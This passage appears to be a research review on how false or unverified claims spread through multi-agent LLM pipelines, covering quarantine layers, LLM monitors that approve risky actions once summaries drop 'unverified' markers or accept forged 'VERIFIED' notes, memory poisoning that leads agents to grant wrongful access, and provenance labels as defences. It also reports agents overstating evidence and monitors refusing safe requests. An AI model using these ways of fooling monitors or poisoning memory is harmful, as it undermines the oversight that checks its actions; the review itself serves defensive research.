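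*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents only 4.4 times, which seems to support hubs directly. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with four kinds of team across nine models and six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. In the independent teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrating agent handed out the work and cross-checked the results.

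The figure of 17.2 measures the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. They also define a ratio of failed tasks, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below gives that ratio, calculated from their average success rates.

| Arrangement | Amplification in the logs | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
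|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised (agents debate) | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid (orchestrator plus direct exchange) | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and the centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. The larger amplification figure, 17.2, is also hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the study reports no coordination failures for them, yet the measure of extra work from such failures is highest for them. In the researchers' regression, amplification had no significant direct effect on success (*p* = 0.658). Because independent agents never read each other's work, the 17.2 is not evidence about agents that confirm one another.

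Other results in the study do suggest that an orchestrator can catch errors. Agents left out facts they needed in 8.3% of cases under central coordination, versus 24.1% in independent teams, and the rate of contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. The benefit depended on the task. Central coordination raised success by 80.8% over a single agent in financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions in parallel, but halved it in a planning task where each step depends on the previous one.

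*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the two figures next to a simple theory of why a hub helps. Suppose *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, and the whole task fails if any error survives. Without checks, the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a hub catches a share *d* of the errors, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. With four agents, a 10% error rate and a hub that catches three errors in four, failure drops from 34% to just under 10%. (In this theory, a team can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. The teams in Kim and colleagues' regression had at most four agents, so 17.2 must be a different quantity.)

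The theory assumes that the hub makes no errors. If the hub in this example also introduced a new error into 27% of tasks, the team would fail about as often as it did without a hub. Whether a hub contains or spreads errors therefore depends on how many it catches and how many it adds. How many it catches depends on whether it checks the workers' claims against a source or only merges their text. In a star, all the workers receive the hub's mistake, and their agreement with it may then look like support.

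A hub can also lose true information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers deliberately damaged messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks because the evidence could reach its destination by another path, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%. The extra paths that help when a message is lost or garbled are harmful when a false message arrives intact.

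The comparison of networks in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read their neighbours' answers each time. Jamshidi measured amplification by dividing the rate of false claims in the last round by the rate in the first. With adversarial claims in circulation, amplification was 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when they all read one another, and 1.45 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have most of the links. Without adversarial claims it was 0.94, so ordinary discussion slightly reduced errors.

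A team of three different models had an amplification of 1.34, while teams made up of a single model had 1.49, 1.28 and 1.20. The mixed team's result is close to the average of the other three, so mixing models brought no visible protection against amplification.

The paper's tables contradict each other, so the exact values are not reliable. By Jamshidi's definition, the published rates for each round imply amplification of 1.58 to 1.84 under attack, but another table gives 1.12 to 1.45. The reported 31,608 answers come to 24 per question, but six agents over five rounds would produce 30 in a single run, and the paper describes 100 runs per configuration. False claims plausibly grow less in a ring than when all agents read one another, as Xie and colleagues' model also predicts. For equal β and δ, however, their model would also predict more growth in the fully connected network than in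 the scale-free one, because ρ(*A*) is largest when every agent reads every other. Jamshidi found the reverse.

### Quarantine, step by step

Quarantine keeps an unverified claim available for checking but out of the context on which agents rely. Xie and colleagues built a version that sits between agents and inspects each message before delivery. It leaves the network as it is, so a company can add it to an existing framework. The software keeps a graph of all claims with their source, time and links to other claims, and marks each one as confirmed or unverified. A message passes through these steps:

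1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the message into atomic claims, each small enough to check on its own.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with the confirmed ones. A claim that follows from them is green, and the software releases it and records it as confirmed. A claim that contradicts them is red. All others are yellow.
3. A policy decides what happens to yellow claims. Under the lightest policy, called Speed in the evaluation, the software forwards them with a tag that marks them as uncertain. Under Balanced, it verifies only those from agents that summarise, combine or decide. Under Strict, it verifies all of them.
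4. To verify a claim, the software retrieves evidence and a language model judges it. The claim becomes green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
5. If a message contains any red claim, the software holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
6. After a fixed number of attempts, the software removes claims that are still red and forwards those that are still yellow with a high-risk tag.

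In the supplier's case, "supplier approved on security" would be yellow, because no confirmed claim supports or contradicts it. Under Speed it would reach the purchasing agent anyway, with a tag. That is quarantine only in a weak sense, since the claim stays out of the confirmed record but enters the next agent's context. Balanced would catch it at the intake agent, whose job is to summarise, and a competent check against the supplier's letter would find nothing to support the word "approved". (Even a green claim would not authorise an order, which requires a separate label.)

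Balanced follows from the findings about hubs. An error in a hub's output reaches more agents than an error in a worker's, so when only some outputs can be verified, checking hubs' outputs does the most good.

### How well the quarantine worked

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, using data analysis tasks, math problems and general knowledge questions. Every run contained one planted falsehood, either plain or disguised in one of two ways. They compared the layer with self-review, in which each agent rereads its own message before sending it, and with AGrail, a filter that blocks whole messages.

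| Defence | Final result free of the falsehood | Same, disguised claims only | Lowest result for one framework and type of claim | Free of the falsehood and usable | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 86% | 58.3% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 90% | 76.7% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 76.7% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-review | 32% | 6% | 0.8% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
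| AGrail | 79% | 69% | 36.7% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

According to the paper's abstract, the layer protects the final result in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average across settings for Speed, the weakest of the three policies. With LangGraph and one type of disguise, Speed protected only 58.3% of runs. A third of the runs used plainly worded claims, which agents often reject without help. The second column, calculated from the published results, excludes those runs, and the three policies' averages fall by one to four points. The layer still made a very large difference, since self-review stopped only 6% of disguised claims.

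Strict used nearly twice as many tokens as Balanced but gained only one percentage point. In a related test, runs with no defence used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. Strict used roughly eight times as many tokens and took about five times as long, though the two tests may not have covered the same mix of tasks. On general knowledge questions, Speed did best, with 92.8% against 89.4% for Strict and 87.2% for Balanced. That set had only 20 questions, so the difference could be chance, or the verifier may have made mistakes.

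When the researchers removed blocking from the layer, the software still examined every claim and used 34,991 tokens per run, but only 3.1% of final results were free of the falsehood, against 2.2% with no defence at all. The end check in Singh and Pawar's experiment had the same weakness.

False blocks are harder to assess because Xie and colleagues do not report how often the layer rejected a true claim, and every run in these tests contained planted errors. The nearest substitute is the share of runs that avoided the falsehood but produced nothing usable. This averaged one or two percent and never exceeded 7.5 percent, whereas for AGrail it was 68 percent, because agents that receive a placeholder instead of a message often cannot finish the job. Checking each claim separately clearly preserves more of the message. But if the layer blocks a true claim and the sender rewrites the message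 without it, the final output may still count as usable, and this measure would not capture the loss.

On a set of claims labelled by people, the model that assigns the colours was right 71.2% of the time, and 80% of the claims it marked green followed from the confirmed ones. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 52 claims, of which the model marked five green, one of them wrongly, so the true error rate could be much higher or lower.

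Wrongly marking a claim green does more harm than wrongly marking it yellow. The software adds green claims to the confirmed record and compares later messages with it, so a true statement that contradicts a false green claim would be marked red and returned to the sender for correction. The quarantine layer is in effect a hub, so it can enforce its errors throughout the network. Jamshidi simulated a similar problem with a different defence, which checks claims, gives less weight to unreliable agents and excludes the worst. This defence reduced the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. When Jamshidi randomly reversed 30% of the verifier's decisions, the rate rose back to 11.9%, and at 40% it reached 14.2%, which is worse than with no defence.

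The quality of the confirmed record matters just as much. Speed doesn't verify yellow claims, so its success must come from tags and from contradictions with facts already in the record. Strict and Balanced relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built themselves, which presumably covered the subjects of the planted claims. A company that has just met a supplier would have no such facts about it on file.

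The protection may also weaken in longer runs. In LangGraph, Speed cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the claim's final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. But βρ(*A*) still exceeded δ in every defended setting that the researchers list, so by their own condition the claim was still growing, by 7% to 15% per step, and the runs ended before it could spread far.

No person takes part in any of these steps. When verification fails to settle a claim, the software tags it and passes it on, which is reasonable for a draft but risky when the next agent is about to pay an invoice. A company could instead hold such claims at a human decision point until someone has checked the source, but that person might face a very long list. Xie and colleagues note that in real logs most claims neither follow from the confirmed ones nor contradict them, so nearly all claims start out yellow.

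## How the word "unverified" disappears

Xie and colleagues' quarantine layer tags unsettled claims, but the tag protects the next agent only if every later summary keeps it and the agent that finally reads the tag acts on it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested both conditions on statements that an action is authorised, the kind of claim that does the most damage in the supplier's case.

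The final reader in these tests is a monitor, a language model that approves or refuses actions proposed by other agents. It usually receives a short note instead of the original messages. Suppose an agent writes that an action is authorised but that nobody has verified this. If a later summary leaves out the second part, the monitor receives a plain authorisation. Hu calls this verification-status laundering. It requires no attacker, because nobody has to add anything false to the note.

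### Four notes about one request

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that are routine with proper authorisation and improper without it, such as paying a $480 refund or giving a contractor temporary read access to an analytics dashboard. Each monitor saw every action with four different notes:

| Condition | What the note says about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing |
| Marker visible | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
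| Marker lost | "this action is authorized" |
| Explicitly verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

The main measure is the status-loss effect:

status-loss effect = approval rate with the marker lost − approval rate with the marker visible

Nine of the monitors were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their approval rate is the average probability they assigned to the answer APPROVE. For two models that run on their providers' servers, the approval rate is the share of approvals among five sampled answers. The monitors could only approve or refuse, whereas a monitor in a working pipeline might also ask for evidence or pass the request to a person.

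### Which monitors heeded the marker

The table shows the five monitors that clearly responded to the marker, followed by three of the six that did not.

| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified | Status-loss effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% | 89 |
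| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% | 93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 11 |

The six monitors in the second group approved 65% to 100% of the risky actions even when the marker was visible. Qwen2.5-3B approved only 4% when the request came alone, but 99% when the note called the action both authorised and unverified. Preserving the marker does not help with such a monitor.

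Among the monitors that did respond, the status-loss effect combines the loss of caution that the marker had added with trust in the bare claim. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the actions with no claim, 9% with the marked claim, and 98% with the bare claim, so about three quarters of the 89-point effect comes from the lost caution. For Llama-3.1-8B, the larger part comes from trust in the bare claim, which raised approval from 24% to 60%.

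Nearly all the monitors approved the claim about as often with no marker as when it was marked "VERIFIED". Once the word "unverified" is gone, they treat an unchecked claim as if someone had checked it. The "VERIFIED" marker was itself only a word in the note, and any earlier agent could have written it.

The marker-lost note omits both the marker and who made the claim. To test these omissions separately, Hu tried a note that called the authorisation "requester-reported" without saying whether anyone had checked it. Llama-3.1-8B then approved 19% of the actions, up from 5% with the marker but down from 60% with the marker-lost note. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87%, so naming the source did little to reduce its approvals. An explicit warning reduced approvals to zero on all three models tested, but this test covered only risky actions.

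The marker also made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to approve legitimate requests. Hu included 16 safe ones, such as restarting a test server that was returning errors, and the model's approval of these fell from 70% to 40%.

Effects were smaller on requests that other researchers had written. WildGuard is a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and ATBench contains safe and unsafe tool calls by agents. On average, nine open-weight monitors approved 16% of WildGuard's harmful requests with no claim, 23% with a claim marked unverified, and 30% with the marker removed. They approved 53%, 63% and 74% of ATBench's unsafe actions, so even a claim marked unverified raised approval in both tests. The notes in these tests kept the words "a supervisor reports", which may explain part of the difference from the first test.

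### What summaries and memory notes keep

To find out how often ordinary agents lose a claim's unverified status, Hu collected 60 summaries and 250 memory notes from small open-weight models. Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether each text preserved the status, weakened it, lost it, or dropped the claim. They agreed on 93% of the texts in both sets.

The summarisers lost the status in six to eight of their 60 summaries (10% to 13%). The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for five to seven of these, while the other four models together lost it once in 48 summaries. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular summariser loses the status.

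Memory notes lost the "unverified" status much more often than summaries did. The share that lost it ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama had kept it in all 12 of its summaries. The two tests used different scenarios, but a model that keeps the status in summaries can evidently still drop it from memory notes, presumably because these have to be shorter. One output that lost the status contained only an instruction to reset the CEO's password and send the new one, "as per authorization".

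Such losses are hard to count automatically. Searching for the word "UNVERIFIED" overcounts them, since some notes express the same doubt in other words. Weaker judge models are also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini classed 75% of the 60 summaries as having lost the status, about six times the rate that the stronger models found. Qwen2.5-7B labeled none of the 250 memory notes "lost", although Qwen2.5-14B had given 163 of them that label.

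### The whole pipeline

Hu then connected the stages. One agent proposed an action with a claim marked "unverified", Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised the proposal, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for memory, and a separate monitor decided on the action.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, marker intact | Risky actions approved after the chain | Safe requests refused, marker intact | Safe requests refused after the chain |
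|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the marker intact, these monitors refused nearly all risky actions but also about half or more of the safe ones, and Qwen2.5-14B refused everything. After the chain, they approved all the safe requests and most of the risky ones. The marker had made them more cautious in general, without making them much better at telling the two kinds of request apart. (Qwen2.5-7B approved 4% here with the marker intact, but 50% in the first test, so details of the prompt evidently matter a good deal.)

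Missing status wording explains less of the rise than one might expect. By Hu's count, the chain removed the status from 15 of the 40 risky notes. Eleven of those also lost the claim of authorisation, which left the monitor with little more than a bare request. The other four kept the claim without its status, which is laundering in the strict sense, and all three monitors approved them. The status wording survived in the remaining 25 notes, but the published averages imply that the monitors still approved about 79%, 63% and 50% of these, compared with 85%, 73% and 68% of the 15 that had lost it.

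A control experiment with a better summariser supports the same conclusion. Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B and changed nothing else. The status wording survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but risky approvals fell by only ten points, from 58% to 48% with Qwen2.5-7B as the monitor and from 53% to 43% with Qwen2.5-14B. The confidence intervals overlap. The same monitors had approved 4% or less when the marker was intact.

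Hu attributes this to the caveat no longer being attached to the claim. A typical note contains the claim that the action "is authorized and within policy", followed by a separate sentence, "Verification not available." A reader could take the second sentence to mean only that a lookup service was down. The memory step probably causes much of this problem. In a separate test without it, summaries by Llama-3.1-8B raised approval by only six points, so a company that tested its summariser alone would have concluded that the pipeline was safe.

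The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the chain also changes the length and tone of the notes, and the only direct test of placement used the four notes that still contained a claim. Qwen2.5-7B approved 99% when the status was at the end of the note and 57% when the same words were next to the claim. Qwen2.5-14B approved 45% and 25%, and Llama-3.1-8B approved 63% and 58%.

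### Attempts to restore the caution

Hu tried to repair the 15 notes that had lost their status by appending "UNVERIFIED, requester-reported" before the monitor read them. Approval fell from 85% to 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68% to 41% for Qwen2.5-14B, but remained well above the 8%, 6% and 0% recorded with the original marked note. Most of the repaired notes no longer contained a claim of authorisation, so the monitor had to infer what was unverified. A company would also need a record of the original status to know which notes to tag.

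Instructing the summariser to preserve provenance removed nearly all of the status-loss effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but only part of it for the Qwen models. Here too, the summaries that still caused problems tended to put the authorisation first and the caveat last. The test covered only the summary, and a later memory step could undo the gain.

Another option is to instruct the monitor to treat an action as authorised only if its authorisation has been verified, and otherwise to refuse or escalate. In principle, losing the marker then does no harm, because a missing status counts against the request. Hu tested this instruction on six monitors. It eliminated the status-loss effect for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it increased the effect for Qwen2.5-1.5B and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many safe requests that came with verified authorisation. Hu recommends carrying the status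 as structured data attached to the claim, although Llama-3.1-8B preserved a status supplied this way in only 10% of summaries.

### Newer models and commercial memory products

Most of Hu's monitors are small models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the strongest current ones. The closest test, in Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, in part of the work, GPT-5.4. An agent had to grant, deny or escalate access requests based on a stored note about a fictional user, Alice. The note listed her as an administrator, but she only had viewer clearance.

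The false note could begin as a casual remark. When a user mentioned Alice's promotion in passing, two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, recorded as fact that she was an administrator. Both did this with all five phrasings that Kwon tried. Four different models running inside mem0 each did it with at least four of the five. A store that kept the conversation word for word did not make this error.

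The wording of the note then largely determined the decision. When the note stated the claim without a hedge, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 81% of requests, apparently every one that the false clearance would have covered. When it read "probably an admin", Sonnet granted none, while three older models granted 24% to 40%. Attributing the claim to a user made no difference to four of the five models, and all five accepted a forged reference to a "system of record". Most models also treated "reportedly an admin" as fact. In 18 of 19 such cases, Sonnet's explanation acknowledged that the claim was unverified, but it granted access anyway. GPT-5.4 discounted nearly all the hedged claims, including hearsay. Stronger models therefore seem to interpret hedges better, but this helps only if the memory store has kept them.

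A remark that was true when made but had since gone out of date caused the same problem. In one test, Alice had been promoted, but the company later revoked her rights in a conversation that never reached the memory store. Sonnet then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, though the test had only four sessions.

The repairs failed much as they did for Hu. An "unverified" tag beside the flat statement reduced Sonnet's wrongful grants from 72% to 52%. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped them, but the agents then escalated every request, including those where the memory was right. Kwon had more success with a prompt that instructed the memory product to preserve the speaker's degree of doubt. On hedged remarks, wrongful grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were confident from the start. The prompt doesn't protect against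 someone who lies confidently.

Letting the agent check a staff directory eliminated wrongful grants in all three models tested, without any needless escalations. However, the directory was always correct, and an agent with such a directory hardly needs the memory entry. These results all come from scenarios constructed by one independent researcher. Kwon also points out that granting these requests would follow the policy in a company where stored clearance is meant to determine access. The experiments show what agents respond to, but provide little evidence of how often wrongful grants happen in practice.

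### Factual claims lose their qualifications too

Summaries also strip the limits from ordinary factual claims. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions by turning findings about particular patients into statements about patients in general, putting past results in the present tense, or turning descriptions into recommendations. The last change resembles the step from "security review complete" to "supplier approved".

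In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the time limit, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such broad conclusions, compared with 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. Claude models were closer to the originals, at 19 to 40. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in medical experts' summaries of the same articles. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, and a change of tense can be harmless, so these figures measure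 departures from the source rather than errors.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies led most of them to produce more summaries with broad conclusions. DeepSeek's number of such summaries rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The later survey *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests one reason. The language models it tested rated sweeping statements about science more highly than both laypeople and experts did, so they may not identify them as inaccurate.

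*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift when five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different degree of certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise it than to lower it. These shifts can accumulate when several agents in a pipeline rephrase the same claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

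A language model made these comparisons of certainty. It matched the average human verdict better than a typical annotator did, but the annotators agreed with one another only weakly, so many of the shifts must be subtle. Prompts reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it. The two studies conflict on temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero because this was associated with fewer broad conclusions. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word, which amounts to the same setting, increased distortion.

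*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the best evidence on current systems. The researchers studied agents that search for sources and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one model collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model then scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, where 3 meant a material overstatement and 4 a severe one.

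| System | Conclusions materially overstated or worse | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% |

The ranges cover four sets of research questions. The rates for material overstatement may be too high, because a model told to look for qualifications will nearly always find some, and a one-sentence conclusion must omit most of them. The severe cases are harder to dismiss, and they are rare in every system except Gemini's. Singha Roy and colleagues attribute part of the problem to agents that barely read their sources, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was also among the most faithful systems, so reading habits cannot explain most of the difference between them. An agent further down the pipeline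 cannot tell from a citation whether an earlier agent opened the page.

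## Labels that separate drafts from decisions

Hu's and Kwon's repairs often failed because a claim's status was part of the text, so any model that rewrote the text could drop the status or separate it from the claim. The alternative is to store the status beside the claim in a database field that the surrounding software fills in and no model can edit. An agent may still shorten the supplier's letter to "supplier approved", but the field will remain "unchecked". The structured status that Hu tried lacked this protection because the summarising model still had to carry it over.

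Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a memory store of this kind in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. A model writes the text of each entry, and the platform records the entry's source, trust level, rewrite history and risk labels, and whether it derives from outside material. The source label depends on the channel the material came through, such as email or a web page. A model that writes "user-confirmed" in the text changes nothing, because the software that permits actions reads only the platform's fields.

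Such labels can survive processing by a commercial memory product. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, kept a separate record of each entry's origin while Mem0, one of the products in Kwon's tests, rewrote the entries. Without protection, agents carried out a planted action in 50% of 96 runs. With the separate record, they never did, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through in both conditions. The protection depends on the first label being right. If a company files its suppliers' mail as internal, everything derived from that mail will also be labeled internal.

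### Two questions, two fields

One field should record whether anyone has checked the claim, who or what did so, and with what result. A second should record whether anyone with the authority to do so has adopted it. The supplier's case can produce all four combinations:

| | Nobody with authority has adopted it | The security officer has adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has checked it** | The memory entry "supplier approved on security" | An approval that the officer signed after reading only the summary |
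| **An engineer has checked it** | "The review found no serious faults" | An approval that the officer signed after reading the engineer's findings |

The engineer's finding may be true, but it doesn't authorise an order. The approval based on the summary does authorise one, even if the supplier never finished its review. If the only label were a "verified" field, an agent could not tell these cases apart.

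Recent proposals tend to use a single scale. Xu and colleagues rank entries, from lowest to highest, as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A user's earlier remark therefore outranks the output of an authenticated tool. That makes sense for questions about what the user wants, but an official register is more reliable than a user's memory for checking whether a supplier holds a certificate.

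Louck sorts material into three classes. Outside material cannot authorise anything, an agent's own notes may provide information, and material from users and trusted tools may support an action. The software intervenes only when untrusted material drives an action, so it would presumably not stop a user's mistaken remark, such as the one about Alice's promotion in Kwon's tests.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on evidence instead. Its records have fields for how strongly a system holds a claim, how uncertain the claim is, what evidence supports it, how reliable the source is, and how open the claim is to manipulation, but no field for who adopted it.

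The established standard for provenance, *PROV-DM* (2013) from the web standards body W3C, has neither field. It describes entities such as documents, the activities that use or produce them, and the people, organisations or programs responsible. In its terms, the memory entry was derived from the intake agent's summary, the summary was derived from the letter, and the letter was attributed to the supplier. Software could follow these links back from the weekly report and find that everything rests on one letter. None of the core relations records that somebody checked or adopted a claim, but a company could extend the standard to add both fields.

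PROV also does not specify how to establish that one thing derives from another. Using a source is not enough, since a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, when an agent writes one sentence with thirty documents in its context, some of them may have contributed nothing to it.

### Who may change a status

Five states are enough for the adoption field. The illustrative rules below draw on several of these proposals, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

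| Change | Who may make it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New entry → draft | Any agent or person, with the software setting the state | Links to its sources |
| Draft → under review | Any agent or person | The exact wording, its premises and a named reviewer |
| Under review → draft | The reviewer | A reason for sending it back |
| Under review → adopted | A person or body with authority over the subject | The evidence examined, the limits of the decision and an expiry date |
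| Adopted → superseded | Whoever has authority to adopt the replacement | An adopted replacement |
| Adopted → revoked | The adopter, a successor or a superior | A reason and a date |

Under these rules, no model can promote its own output or another model's. A second model may check a claim and enter the result in the verification field under its own name, but that doesn't give it authority over purchasing. If a company wants software to approve small routine orders without asking anyone, a person adopts a rule, for example that agents may reorder printer paper up to €100 a month, and the software applies it.

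Summarising a text never raises its status, and even a summary of an adopted decision is only a draft with a link to the original. Suppose the security officer decides that the supplier may host test data until 31 March, and an agent shortens this to "supplier approved". The purchasing agent has to follow the link before it acts, and will find that the decision doesn't cover customer data. Changing the wording of an adopted decision also creates a new draft. Louck applies the same principle to payments by tying a user's authorisation to one specific action, so the authorisation lapses if the payee later changes.

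A superseded decision has a replacement that agents can use, whereas a revoked one leaves nothing in force. To revoke a decision, software must change the field and also do the harder work of finding the conclusions and actions that depend on that decision.

### The weakest premise

For the verification field, a conclusion is no better verified than its weakest necessary premise. Xu and colleagues state the corresponding rule for authority:

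authority(*q*) ≤ min { authority(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }

Here *q* is a claim in memory and each *o* is a source that supports it. Only an event the platform has recorded, such as the user's confirmation for the same target and purpose, can raise *q* above this limit.

Suppose the purchasing agent concludes that an order complies with company policy. This requires three premises:

- The supplier is a registered company, which a program has checked against the official register.
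- The price is within budget, which the accounting system has confirmed.
- The supplier has passed a security review, which nobody has checked.

The conclusion is unchecked, and more evidence about the budget would not change that. The weekly report may contain two claims with different statuses. "The agent placed the order on Tuesday" can be checked against the ordering system's log, while "the supplier meets our security requirements" still rests on the letter. Each claim therefore needs its own status, rather than one status for the whole report.

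The rule also applies when the next agent closes the loop by retrieving the report as evidence of the supplier's security. The claim is still labeled unchecked, and because a minimum can't be higher than any of its inputs, repeating the loop can't raise the claim's status.

A conclusion is at most as reliable as its weakest premise, and it can be less reliable. If it needs three independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. The reasoning may also be wrong even when every premise is right, as when an agent infers "approved" from "complete". A new conclusion should therefore be labeled unchecked until somebody has examined the inference as well as the premises. A conclusion that an agent draws from adopted decisions is still a draft, because their adoption does not carry over to it.

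The rule goes back to work on military computers. In 1977 Kenneth Biba described integrity levels, which protect important data from corruption by less trustworthy programs and data. (Earlier models had mainly protected secrets.) Lecture notes from Purdue University describe one of his policies, in which the integrity level *i* of a program *s* changes when it reads an object *o*:

new *i*(*s*) = min { *i*(*s*), *i*(*o*) }

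When the program then writes to an object with a higher level, that object's level falls to the program's. Biba's strictest policy forbids a program to read anything below its own level, which would stop an intake agent from opening incoming post. The policy in the formula lets the agent read the post but lowers the level of everything it writes afterwards, including notes based only on the company's own records. Labelling individual claims avoids this if the software can identify which sources each claim depends on.

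### Where the rule is too strict

The word "necessary" matters. Suppose the supplier's letter states that it holds a security certificate, and an employee also finds the certificate in the issuer's register. Either source alone would support the claim. If the software took the minimum over both, the unchecked letter would drag the claim down to "unchecked", and the agent could improve its label by leaving the letter out. The rule should apply within each independent line of support, and the claim should then take the status of the best line:

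status(*c*) ≤ max over lines of support [ min over the premises in that line ]

This still adds no weight when two independent, moderately reliable sources agree, although their agreement makes the claim more likely. Louck counts agreement only when at least two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a bank, support the value an action depends on. Copies of an outside claim don't count, and no entry can corroborate itself. Without the required support, the user has to authorise the action.

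In a test with eight models, removing the corroboration route kept the attack success rate at zero but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77%. Corroboration makes the strict rule workable, but it only provides evidence about facts. Confirming in two registers that a bank account belongs to the supplier doesn't show that anyone at the company has decided to pay the supplier.

To count sources properly, the software has to recognise copies. Li and colleagues trace each source to its root and count all sources with the same root as one. The memory entry, the order and the weekly report would therefore count as one source.

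Their prototype also limits how far a single message can change what the system believes. A model proposes a change, software checks the evidence, and the change is then accepted, reduced, quarantined or rejected. The largest permitted change is:

*B* = η *Q* (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)

*Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* the uncertainty about the claim, *r* the amount of pressure in the message, such as urgency or repetition, and η a scaling factor. With η = 1, *Q* = 0.5, *u* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. A message that tries to raise the system's commitment to a claim from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise it only to 0.3. Three more such messages could still bring it to 0.9, so the prototype also compares the total change with all the evidence received so far. (A sliding scale suits beliefs better than permissions, because nobody can authorise 30% of a payment.)

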